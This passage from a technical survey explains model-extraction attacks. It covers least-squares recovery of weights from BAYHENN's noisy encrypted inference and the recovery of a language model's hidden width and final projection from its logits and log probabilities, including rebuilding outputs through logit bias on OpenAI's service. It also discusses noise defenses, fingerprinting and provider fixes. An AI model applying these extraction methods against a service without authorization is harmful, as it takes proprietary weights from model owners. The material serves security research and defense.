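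BAYHENN was faster than GAZELLE, the best earlier system, and slightly less accurate. On handwritten digits, with four sets of weights per query, BAYHENN reached 98.93% accuracy in 1.36 seconds, while GAZELLE reached 99.05% in 6.29 seconds. On images of breast cancer tissue, BAYHENN reached 83.36% in 4.17 seconds and GAZELLE reached 83.58% in 21.64 seconds. BAYHENN also sent about 0.8 MB for a digit, compared with 78 MB for GAZELLE. The experiments measured accuracy, running time and communication, but did not include any attempt to recover the weights.

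Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Model with Error*, refuted BAYHENN's security claim with a theoretical analysis and experiments. They formally defined two threat models and what an attacker may ask of the server. A client that follows the protocol and only analyzes what it receives can recover all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN. Recovering a whole network takes either more queries or a client that breaks the protocol. The recovered network is then "as good as" the Bayesian approximation that the server runs in place of the owner's network.

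If the server draws fresh weights for each query, least squares can still recover their mean. Each output is the mean weights times the input, plus an error whose size depends on the input but whose average is zero for every input. The least-squares estimate therefore converges to the mean weights. If each weight has standard deviation s and the layer has d unit-variance inputs, the output error is about s√d, and n samples reduce the error in each mean weight to about s√(d/n). Reducing that error to s/10 takes about 100d samples. For a layer with 84 inputs and four sets of weights per query, this is 8,400 samples, or 2,100 queries. The variances can also be estimated from the squared residuals, whose average at a given input is a linear function of the variances, with the squared inputs as coefficients.

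Convolutional layers are even easier to recover if the server runs the protocol as written. The same draw of the weights applies at every position of the image, so a single 28 by 28 image gives at least 576 equations for the 26 unknowns of a 5 by 5 kernel on one channel. A client could recover that draw almost exactly from one sufficiently varied image, and average the draws from many queries to approximate the means.

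### Why the hardness depends on modular arithmetic

In the learning with errors problem, an attacker tries to find a secret vector s of whole numbers between 0 and q - 1. The attacker receives random vectors a, each with the value a·s + e mod q, where e is a small random error and mod q means taking the remainder after division by q. Regev proved in 2005 that, with suitable settings, finding s is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. BAYHENN's outputs include small errors but are not reduced mod q.

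If the secret is the single number 5 and q = 17, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 5, 10, 15 and 3, because 20 leaves a remainder of 3. Without the remainders, the outputs would be 5, 10, 15 and 20. A guess of 6 would then be wrong by 1 to 4, and a guess of 12 by 7 to 28. The prediction errors shrink as the guess improves, so least squares can find the best answer directly. With remainders and random inputs, every wrong guess gives errors spread evenly over all 17 possible remainders, so 6 looks no better than 12. *NoMod* (2025) describes the same obstacle for machine-learning attacks, which have trouble modeling wraparound.

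Elimination, which solves for one unknown at a time, works in modular arithmetic when the data are exact. It fails when the data are noisy because modular division can enlarge the errors. For example, dividing by 3 mod 17 means multiplying by 6, since 3 × 6 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1. An error of 1 then becomes an error of 6, and after a few steps the errors cover the whole range of remainders.

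BAYHENN's encryption works modulo a 20-bit number, but the values must not wrap around, or the client would decrypt the wrong activations. The client therefore receives ordinary linear equations with noise. It can also repeat an input as often as it likes, whereas the attacker in learning with errors gets a new random vector each time. An attacker who could request the same vector repeatedly could average away the error, even in modular equations, and then solve the exact equations by elimination.

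Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues (2018) analyzed the problem without remainders in *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS*, a year before BAYHENN. They proved that least squares followed by rounding recovers a secret vector of integers. The same method works for 8-bit weights because each weight is a whole number of steps. With k unknowns and Gaussian inputs and errors, one of their two conditions is that the number of samples be at least 32(σ_e/σ_a)² ln(2k), where σ_e and σ_a are the standard deviations of the error and of each input. For the 8-bit example, measured in steps, this comes to about 1,530, close to the 1,710 pairs calculated above.

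Bootle and colleagues' other condition, which keeps the inputs well conditioned, requires about 1.7 million samples for 768 unknowns. They call the constant in this condition rather large and attribute it to the general lemma they used. Their simulations succeeded with fewer samples than the theory required. They also proved that every method needs a number of samples on the order of (σ_e/σ_a)², so least squares uses only a logarithmic factor more than the minimum. Noise can therefore hide the weights only if it is overwhelmingly larger than the inputs, which would make a neural network's outputs useless.

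BAYHENN's mistake had a precedent. In 2017, researchers studying BLISS, a digital signature scheme, found that its implementations leaked a noisy linear function of the secret key through power use or electromagnetic signals. They didn't use this leak because solving for the key looked like learning with errors. Their attack used a different leak, worked on only about 7% of keys, and took over a month of processor time. Bootle and colleagues noticed that the noisy equations involved no modular reduction, so the key could be found by least squares. In simulations, their attack worked on every key and ran in minutes, although it needed about 20,000 signatures instead of 512.

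Even without remainders, noise can protect a secret if it depends on the secret in the right way. Dilithium, a signature scheme adopted by the US standards agency, uses rejection sampling. Suppose the secret part of a value is a whole number between -1 and 1, and the signer adds a random whole number between -10 and 10, publishing the sum only if it lies between -9 and 9. All published values are then equally likely whatever the secret part is, so they reveal nothing about it. Yates, Pierrottet and colleagues (2025) ran the least-squares attack on simulated signatures of this kind, without any leaked side information, in *Security Analysis of Integer Learning with Errors with Rejection Sampling*, and their results supported the scheme's security. Least squares requires noise that is independent of the signal, as *Solving Concealed ILWE and its Application for Breaking Masked Dilithium* (2025)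 points out, and rejection sampling breaks that independence.

A network owner cannot directly copy this method from signature schemes. A signature only has to pass a check, but the client in BAYHENN must apply a nonlinear function to the value it receives, so that value must contain information about the layer's true output.

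## Finding the hidden width from singular values

An observer who sees only a layer's outputs cannot solve for its weights, because the inputs are unknown too. But if the layer has fewer inputs than outputs, the observer can find the number of inputs from the outputs alone. The best-known case is the final layer of a language model, which multiplies a vector of h numbers by a matrix called the final projection to produce l scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the open model LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. The hidden width h is the length of the vector that the model passes between its layers, and many companies keep it secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented the method at about the same time.

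### The rank of the outputs

Let the n rows of Y be the observed outputs and the n rows of H the matching hidden vectors, which the observer cannot see. The final projection W has l rows and h columns and usually no bias. Without a bias, Y = HW^T, so each output is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, and the rank of Y is at most h, however large n is.

The rank of Y equals h if W and H both have rank h. Then W^T W has an inverse, and multiplying Y by W(W^T W)^-1 gives back H. Multiplying by a matrix cannot raise the rank, so the rank of Y is at least the rank of H, which is h. The observer doesn't need to know W or H for this to hold. Carlini and colleagues consider both conditions very likely. H has lower rank only if the hidden vectors for all prompts lie in a smaller subspace, and W has lower rank only if its h columns, each with l entries, are linearly dependent.

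With h = 1 and l = 3, W is a single column, for example (2, -1, 3). The hidden values 1, 2 and -0.5 give the outputs (2, -1, 3), (4, -2, 6) and (-1, 0.5, -1.5). All three lie on one line through the origin, so the singular values of Y are 8.57, 0 and 0. Only one is nonzero, which gives h = 1.

Services that return scores usually give log probabilities instead of logits. A token's log probability is its logit minus a number shared by every token in that output, and this shift can add one dimension to the outputs. Finlayson and colleagues remove the shift by subtracting each output's mean. This leaves the logits minus their mean, which, like the original logits, span at most h dimensions.

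### Finding the drop in rounded data

Rounding errors usually make every singular value positive. Suppose the observer of the toy layer records the second output as (4.01, -2, 6) and the third as (-1, 0.51, -1.5). The rank is now 3, and the singular values are about 8.58, 0.010 and 0.0035. The first is about 860 times the second, but the second is only about three times the third. Carlini and colleagues sort the singular values from largest to smallest, divide each by the next, and take the position of the largest ratio as the numerical rank. Differences between neighbors would be a poor guide because a few directions usually dominate the logits, so the largest differences come at the start of the list.

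*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) uses Weyl's inequality to explain why small errors don't hide the drop. Adding an error matrix to Y changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the error matrix. In the toy case this bound is 0.01, so the two singular values that should be zero cannot rise above 0.01.

The observer needs more than h outputs, because n outputs give at most n singular values. With h or fewer, all of them may be substantial, so no drop appears. Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048. Every singular value was substantial with fewer than 2,048 outputs, and the number of substantial values stayed at 2,048 as they added more. An observer who doesn't know h can keep adding outputs for new prompts until this number stops growing. Finlayson and colleagues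 found that slightly more than h outputs, such as 1,000 extra, were enough.

The observer doesn't need the scores of all l tokens. A subset of the tokens corresponds to a subset of the rows of W, and more than h of these rows almost always still have rank h. In the toy case, the first two coordinates of the outputs are (2, -1), (4, -2) and (-1, 0.5), which again lie on one line. The first coordinate alone would give a rank of 1 whatever the width was. For a model with a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, about 4,200 scores per output are enough, or 4% of the total.

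### Widths measured on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models whose widths are public.

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six measurements were correct to within one. When LLaMA 7B's weights were stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, the same number of outputs still gave the right width. Finlayson and colleagues tested Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024 and found the drop in singular values at exactly the right place each time.

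GPT-2 Small was the exception. Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 queries on it and computed the singular values of its final hidden vectors directly. In the low-precision bfloat16 format, the vectors spanned 757 directions, matching the method's estimate. In 64-bit arithmetic, they spanned all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. The hidden vectors therefore do vary in the other 11 directions, but so little that bfloat16 rounding hides it.

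All these measurements used complete outputs. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which a service returns only the log probability of the token the model produces. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt reveals the log probabilities of many tokens, but each prompt reveals a different set. They kept a group of prompts and only the tokens that appeared under all of them, which gave a smaller matrix with no gaps. Across 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12.

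The count cannot exceed the number of shared tokens, so too little sampling gives an underestimate. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, even at the largest budget of about 800 billion tokens. When the estimate came within 30% of the true width, the method cost 12 to 190 times as much as that of Carlini and colleagues. Ellis and colleagues also rounded each estimate to a multiple of 128, because designers usually choose round widths. The same rounding would correct GPT-2 Small's 757 to 768 but would turn GPT-2 XL's 1,599 into 1,536.

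### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The count can also show whether a model applies LayerNorm or RMSNorm just before its final projection. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's mean, which restricts the vectors to h - 1 dimensions, but its learned shifts then move them off the origin, so they span all h dimensions and the count is h. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels the shifts, and the count falls to h - 1. With RMSNorm, the count stays at h after this subtraction, because RMSNorm doesn't remove each vector's mean.

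The two-entry LayerNorm described earlier has only two outputs, (1, 3) and (3, 1), which have rank 2. Subtracting their average, (2, 2), leaves (-1, 1) and (1, -1), which have rank 1. RMSNorm over two entries can return (1, 1), (1, -1) and (-1, 1), among other vectors, and these still have rank 2 after the observer subtracts their average.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed that the count drops for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. The test always worked on 32-bit models. At lower precision, it worked only when they subtracted the average of all outputs instead of a single output, and computed that average at the lower precision. The count also did not drop for Gopher-7B, which uses RMSNorm but has bias terms elsewhere, so such biases do not cause a false positive.

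### How much noise hides the width

Khilar added independent random noise to the logits of a toy model of width 64 whose logits had a typical size of 1. The ratio at the drop fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise, from about 24,800 at a noise level of 0.0001 to 248 at 0.01 and 2.56 at 1.0. Even at 1.0, where the noise was as large as the logits, the ratio at the drop was still the largest, and the method returned 64. This noise spreads over all l directions of the output space, while the logits are concentrated in 64. The toy model is probably a favorable case, because some directions in a real model can be much weaker than the rest, as in GPT-2 Small, and noise hides those first.

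Boyle and colleagues tried several kinds of noise on Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096, using 10,000 outputs of 32,000 scores each. When they added 0.1 to a random half of the scores in each output, the drop in singular values at 4,096 remained clear. Adding 0.5 left a bend in the curve at the same place. With 1 or 2, no drop or bend was visible there.

Adding 2 to half the logits lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.8% to 49.3%. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to a quarter of the logits also hid the width and left accuracy at 55.3%. Boyle and colleagues preferred to pass the logits through softplus, a smooth increasing function, before adding this noise, which left accuracy at 56.6%. But that version changes the probabilities much more. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, was 3.27,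 compared with 0.12 for the noise alone. The model's preferred tokens mostly stay the same, but customers who use the probabilities get distorted values.

If each query gets new random noise, an observer can repeat a prompt and average out the noise. Boyle and colleagues found that independent noise began to lose its effect after about 40 repetitions, so they computed the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key. The same prompt then always gives the same noise.

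Some kinds of noise don't hide the width, however large they are. Adding one fixed vector to every output raises the rank of the output matrix by at most one. Multiplying each output by its own random factor, between 1 and 11 in one experiment, keeps the outputs in the same subspace.

Boyle and colleagues also tried sorting the noise to preserve the order of the tokens, so that the token with the highest logit received the largest noise value, the next token the second largest, and so on. This failed in a more surprising way, because the singular values of the sorted noise alone, without the logits, showed the drop at the hidden width. The order of the tokens is thus enough to reveal the width. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports the same for Pythia-70M, with a proof that assumes the logits are approximately Gaussian, with equal variance and low correlation.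 A service that returns only a complete ranking of its tokens may therefore still reveal its width.

### What the count measures

The count of significant singular values is the number of dimensions the logits span, at the precision of the data. It equals the nominal width only if the model uses every direction of its hidden vector and no later linear step is narrower. Suppose a company compresses the final projection of a model of width 768 into two matrices, one mapping 768 numbers to 512 and the other mapping those to logits. The observer then counts 512, although the model still passes vectors of 768 numbers between its layers. In general, the count gives the width of the narrowest linear bottleneck in use after the last nonlinear function.

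Counting singular values can miss a bottleneck that comes before a nonlinear function. In Khilar's toy model with 8-dimensional inputs, the tanh spreads the hidden vectors over 40 dimensions, so the singular values drop sharply after the 40th and show no sign of the narrower stage.

Errors in the data can also make the count too high, since each corrupted output can add a dimension. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600, and suggested this as the reason for an unusual count on a commercial model. Even a correct width is only a rough guide to a model's size. Most known models of width 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, can have many more.

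The method cannot find h if the outputs can fill the whole output space. This happens when the vocabulary is no larger than the hidden width, as in some models that read and write single bytes. It can also happen if the model ends in two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and that intermediate layer is at least as wide as the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues considered this design but noted that it needs many more weights. With 32,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have over a billion, compared with 131 million for an ordinary final projection at width 4,096.

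### Faking a larger width

A provider can make a trained model look wider without retraining it. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small by adding columns to the final projection, orthogonal to the existing ones, and appending random numbers to each hidden vector. The singular values then drop at 1,024 instead of near 768. The new columns must be small enough to barely affect the model's predictions, but large enough that their singular values look like those of real directions.

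In the toy case, the provider could add the column (0.1, 0.2, 0), which is orthogonal to (2, -1, 3), and draw the random numbers 0.6, -1.1 and 0.4 for the three outputs. The singular values become about 8.6, 0.24 and 0, so the observer counts two directions instead of one.

The random numbers have to stay the same when a prompt is repeated. Otherwise an attacker could subtract two outputs for the same prompt, which would cancel the real part and leave only the contribution of the fake columns. For the altered GPT-2 Small, counting the singular values of many such differences would give 256, and subtracting this from 1,024 would give the original width of 768. Computing the random numbers from the hidden vector with a secret key, as Boyle and colleagues did for their noise, would keep them the same for repeated prompts.

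### The rank of a private adapter

The same count can reveal something about how a company fine-tuned a public model. A common method, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA, called an adapter. A turns the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output, so the adapter's rank is at most r, which is usually small.

If only the final projection has an adapter, the public and private models compute the same hidden vector x for the same prompt, and their logits differ by BAx. A matrix of these differences for many prompts therefore has rank at most r, so its number of nonzero singular values is a lower bound on r. With enough varied prompts, this number usually equals r.

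Adapters in earlier layers can break this bound, because later nonlinear functions can spread a small change over many directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that the change in a model's activations may have an effective rank well above r. This can happen to the total change after several adapted layers, but not to one adapter's direct contribution BAx, which always lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of B.

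An observer can still bound the rank of an adapter on the final projection by stacking both models' outputs in one matrix. The public model's logits are weighted sums of the h columns of W, and the private model's logits are weighted sums of those columns and the r columns of B. The stacked matrix therefore has rank at most h + r, however much the hidden vectors have changed. With h = 768 and r = 8, the rank is at most 776, while two unrelated final projections of the same width would usually give 1,536. Finlayson and colleagues suggested detecting adapters from a low-rank change in the outputs, but left an efficient algorithm to future work.

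*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) applies the ratio test to weights instead of outputs. Subtracting the weight matrices of two models adapted from the same base leaves the difference between their adapters. This difference has rank at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. If the pairwise differences among three adapters have ranks 12, 20 and 24, the smallest adapter ranks that fit are 4, 8 and 16. This method found every unknown rank correctly in the paper's tests.

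## Recovering a language model's final projection from its logits

The singular value decomposition that gives the hidden width also gives most of the final projection. As before, the rows of Y are the observed logit vectors, the rows of H are the hidden vectors, which the observer cannot see, and Y = HW^T, where W has one row for each of the l tokens and h columns. Carlini and colleagues decompose the logits as Y = USV^T and keep only the h singular values above the drop. Multiplying Y^T by U then gives

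VS = Y^T U = W(H^T U) = WG.

The observer can compute the left side from the logits alone. The right side is the true matrix W times an h-by-h matrix G = H^T U. G is invertible whenever H has rank h, but the observer does not know H and so cannot compute G.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) give the logits (2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8, 1.4). In each output, the third logit equals half the first plus the second, so the third row of W must equal half the first row plus the second row. Without further information, the logits determine only this relation. The rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) satisfy it too, and they give the same logits if the hidden vectors are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 0.8).

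In a model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W has 131,072,000 entries and G has 16,777,216. The observer can choose coordinates in which the first 4,096 rows of the recovered matrix form the identity matrix. The logits then determine the other 27,904 rows, which contain about 114 million numbers, leaving about 13% of the matrix undetermined. If the service returns log probabilities instead of logits, another 4,096 numbers are also undetermined, because adding the same row to every row of W doesn't change the probabilities.

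Carlini and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on the same six open models whose widths they had estimated. The test requires the true W, which they used to find the matrix G that best aligned the recovered matrix with W by least squares. They then computed the root-mean-square error that remained. It ranged from 0.00003 for Pythia-1.4B to 0.0006 for GPT-2 XL, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

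### Why more logits do not remove the ambiguity

Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a transformer's final projection W exactly from its logits, however many or precise they are. Their proof constructs a second model that has a different final projection but returns the same logits for every prompt.

Suppose first that the transformer has no normalization layers. Each layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an invertible matrix S on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by S^-1 on the right, then every vector x in the stream becomes Sx. Each layer undoes this change when it reads, so its internal computation stays the same. The final projection W becomes WS^-1, and the logits are unchanged because WS^-1Sx = Wx.

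Normalization rules out most choices of S. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor, and the construction works only if normalizing Sx gives S times the normalized x. S must therefore preserve the length of every vector, which makes it an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, with or without a reflection). For LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, Carlini and colleagues use only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) in place. The small constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero does not affect the argument, because it is added to a squared length that S preserves.

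An owner could therefore rotate a model's internal coordinates, and no customer could detect it from the logits. Khilar likewise concludes that logits alone allow recovery up to a rotation at best.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Reducing the ambiguity to a rotation also relies on the last normalization layer giving all the hidden vectors the same length. They therefore lie on a sphere, which the projection maps to an ellipsoid. If the normalization layer also adds learned shifts, they only move the ellipsoid's center.

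The hidden vectors in the example all have length 1, so the first two logits lie on an ellipse. An observer can write it as p z1² + 2q z1 z2 + r z2² = 1, with p, q and r unknown. The three outputs give the equations 4p = 1, r = 1 and 1.44p + 1.92q + 0.64r = 1, so p = 0.25, q = 0 and r = 1. This ellipse has half-axes of 2 and 1 along the coordinate axes, so the first two rows of W have lengths 2 and 1 and are perpendicular. The alternative rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) no longer fit, because their hidden vectors have lengths 2, 1 and 1.44. The rows (0, 2), (-1, 0) and (-1, 1) still fit, because they are the true rows turned by 90 degrees.

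An observer who knows W up to a rotation knows the length of every token's row and the angle between any two rows. At a width of 4,096, a rotation has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters. The ellipsoid therefore reduces the number of undetermined parameters in W from about 16.8 million to about 8.4 million, out of 131 million. The recovered W includes the normalization layer's gains, multiplied into its columns, much as regression on a convolutional layer returns weights merged with batch normalization.

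Carlini and colleagues have an efficient algorithm only for the first stage, recovery up to an invertible matrix. For a model with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that stage needs about 5,000 outputs, which take up 1.3 GB in 64-bit numbers. The second stage, fitting the ellipsoid, is also a linear problem, but an ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 coefficients, or 8,394,752 at this width, and each output supplies one equation. Storing that system would take about 560 terabytes, and the time to solve it grows with the sixth power of h. Carlini and colleagues ran this stage on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, and called it prohibitive for large ones.

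Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated the cost of the outputs alone at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.18 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

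They also timed a fitting algorithm on 64 processors for widths from 8 to 256. Extrapolating to a typical 70-billion-parameter model gives a running time of thousands of years, though they warn that this estimate is only meant to give intuition. Graphics processors lacked the memory for wide models, and approximate methods were far too inaccurate. They leave open whether a much faster algorithm exists.

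The fit works well on small models. For a one-million-parameter model of width 64, the fitted ellipsoid closely matched the true one, but its singular values were slightly too small. This happens because the constant that prevents division by zero leaves the hidden vectors just inside the sphere instead of on it. Noise causes larger errors. In Khilar's toy model, also of width 64, recovery up to a rotation was accurate to about 10^-15 without noise. The error grew roughly in proportion to the noise, reaching 0.0003 at a noise level of 0.01 and 0.036 at 1.0.

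Finlayson and colleagues (2024) suggested an easier way to recover W up to a rotation, by assuming that all its rows have length 1. The row lengths in Pythia models are small and roughly normally distributed, so the assumption holds only approximately. It also gives only one equation per token, so a model with width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have 32,000 equations for about 8.4 million unknowns.

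### Could quantized weights settle the rest?

Carlini and colleagues also suggest that low-precision storage might make it possible to remove the ambiguity, including the rotation. If the provider stores W in 4 or 8 bits per weight, its entries lie on a grid. Nearly all of the infinitely many matrices that fit the logits have entries between grid points.

In the example, the entries of W are whole numbers. Rotating its rows by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), (-0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which an observer could reject because the entries aren't all whole numbers. Rotating them by 90 degrees gives whole numbers again, so the observer couldn't reject the result on that basis. More generally, reordering the columns of W keeps every entry on the grid, and so does flipping a column's sign if the grid is symmetric around zero. At best, an observer could therefore recover W up to the order of its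 columns and, if the grid is symmetric, their signs. This would still be close to a bit-for-bit copy.

Rounding to the nearest grid value worked for ordinary layers because each estimate was already within half a step of the stored weight. It fails here because each entry of the recovered matrix is a mixture of 4,096 stored weights in unknown proportions, so rounding it doesn't recover a stored weight. The observer would have to find millions of mixing coefficients that put all 131 million entries on the grid at once.

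The problem can also be stated in terms of lattices. If all the weights share one step, each column of W is that step times a vector of 32,000 whole numbers, and this vector lies in the h-dimensional space that the logits span. The whole-number vectors in that space form a lattice, and the ones that come from W are unusually short. Much public-key cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems like finding short vectors in a lattice with thousands of dimensions. Carlini and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, but that this does not make every instance hard. Nobody has shown whether trained projections are easy instances.

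The recovered matrix would also contain small errors, and if the owner quantizes the rows of the projection separately, each token would have its own unknown quantization step. If the owner keeps the final projection in 16 bits and quantizes only the other layers, the observer would have no useful grid.

### When the hidden vectors are known

All of this difficulty comes from not knowing the hidden vectors H. An observer who knows them can skip the decomposition and solve Y = HW^T for W by least squares, as for any other linear layer, with no rotation or other change of coordinates left undetermined.

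This happens when a company puts a private layer on top of a public encoder, since anyone can run the encoder. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied such text classifiers built on the public language model BERT. They solved for the differences between the classes' log probabilities. This leaves undetermined only a shift common to all classes, which a softmax always hides.

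The tests used two encoders, BERT-base with vectors of 768 entries and a smaller one with 512. The tasks were SST-2, which is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and MNLI, which is to classify the relation between two sentences into three classes. When the owner had left the encoder unchanged, the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries needed was the length of the vector for SST-2 and twice that for MNLI, so at most 1,536 for BERT-base.

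The copies were worse when the owner fine-tuned the encoder together with the private layer, because the public encoder then gives only approximate hidden vectors. Agreement with the original fell steadily as the owner's learning rate increased. At the highest rate, the best copies of the SST-2 classifier agreed with the original about ten percentage points less often than copies made by the leading imitation method, which trains a new model on the service's answers. However, least squares used 1,821 queries, while imitation used 67,349. On MNLI the copies were poor and improved only slowly with more queries. Errors in the inputs would explain this, since more data does not average them out.

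Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also combined the two methods. They first trained an imitation of the whole model, then used its encoder to compute better hidden vectors and solved for the last layer again by least squares, reusing the same answers from the service. With enough queries, this almost always beat imitation alone, by up to 3 points in accuracy and 4 in agreement.

Ordinary sentences from the task worked better as queries than random strings, so a provider could not easily tell them from normal use. But an owner has a reason to fine-tune the encoder, because doing so made the original classifier more accurate and harder to copy.

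### Tests on OpenAI's models

Commercial services do not return complete logit vectors. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. The researchers combined the results of many queries to rebuild complete logit vectors with about 23 bits of precision, close to the 24 that a 32-bit floating-point number holds. A version that used no log probabilities reached 18 bits but needed about 15 times as many queries for each logit.

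They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything and tested the five models it approved. OpenAI confirmed that every width they recovered was exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not run |
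| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not run |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not run |

The paper's main text describes both attacks as successful on all five models, but its results table marks the matrix recovery as not implemented on the last three, to protect their weights. The errors for ada and babbage were measured after aligning the recovered matrix with the true one through an h-by-h matrix, so they do not mean that anyone obtained the stored weights. OpenAI had retired the first three models by the time of publication and agreed to the release of their widths, but it asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers deleted all the data after the tests.

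Before deleting the ada and babbage data, they ran their test for the normalization layer, which pointed to LayerNorm for both models. That fits what is public about GPT-3, whose design follows GPT-2 almost entirely. They could not repeat the test for GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its data.

The final projection is a small part of a model, with 131 million of LLaMA 7B's roughly 7 billion parameters, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen projection and no obvious way to go further. With the projection, the observer can compute the final hidden vector for any prompt, up to the same unknown change of coordinates. These vectors are the outputs of the layers below, but the inputs to those layers remain hidden, so the observer has no activation pairs from which to recover them.

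Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, from nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that corrupted outputs had made it appear larger. The guess is reasonable but uncertain, because the observed range contains 4,608, which is 36 × 128, and that width would explain the drop without any corrupted outputs. Carlini and colleagues knew the widths of two related models but could not publish them.

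### Identifying a model from its outputs

The space that a model's logits span also identifies the model. The logits of two models of width h span different h-dimensional spaces that almost always overlap very little, so an output from one model will not lie in the other's space. Checking whether an output came from a given model takes one least-squares fit and doesn't require the prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on successive checkpoints of Pythia-70M. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's space and left a clear residual in the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. They suggested that customers could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes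 by a low-rank amount, the provider has probably applied an adapter, and if it changes completely, a full retraining is likely. An auditor could also catch a company selling someone else's open model in violation of its license, unless the company had fine-tuned the model slightly to escape the test.

Because of these uses, Finlayson and colleagues viewed the exposure differently from Carlini and colleagues, arguing that its benefits for accountability outweigh the harm to providers and that providers need not change their services.

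However, a space is a weak signature, because anyone who recovers it can construct fake outputs that lie in it. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues uses the ellipsoid instead. They forged the weaker signature for four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS, by moving each model's outputs into the spaces of the others. The distance to the ellipsoid still identified the true source by a margin of several orders of magnitude. It also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

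Checking whether a point lies on a known ellipsoid takes little compute, but the time needed to find an unknown ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose treating the ellipsoid as a secret key. A provider could give it to a trusted third party, who could judge whether a disputed output really came from the provider's model. This is much weaker protection than a cryptographic signature, since the time needed to forge an output grows only polynomially. A provider can also remove the signature by altering its outputs, and somebody could assemble a false text from genuine outputs saved earlier.

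### What providers changed, and what services return now

Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper gives no further detail about these changes, but it does describe the possible defenses and the drawbacks of each.

Removing logit bias is the simplest defense. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to rebuild complete outputs without it. But customers use it to block unwanted words and steer what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still let them block words and would stop the attack.

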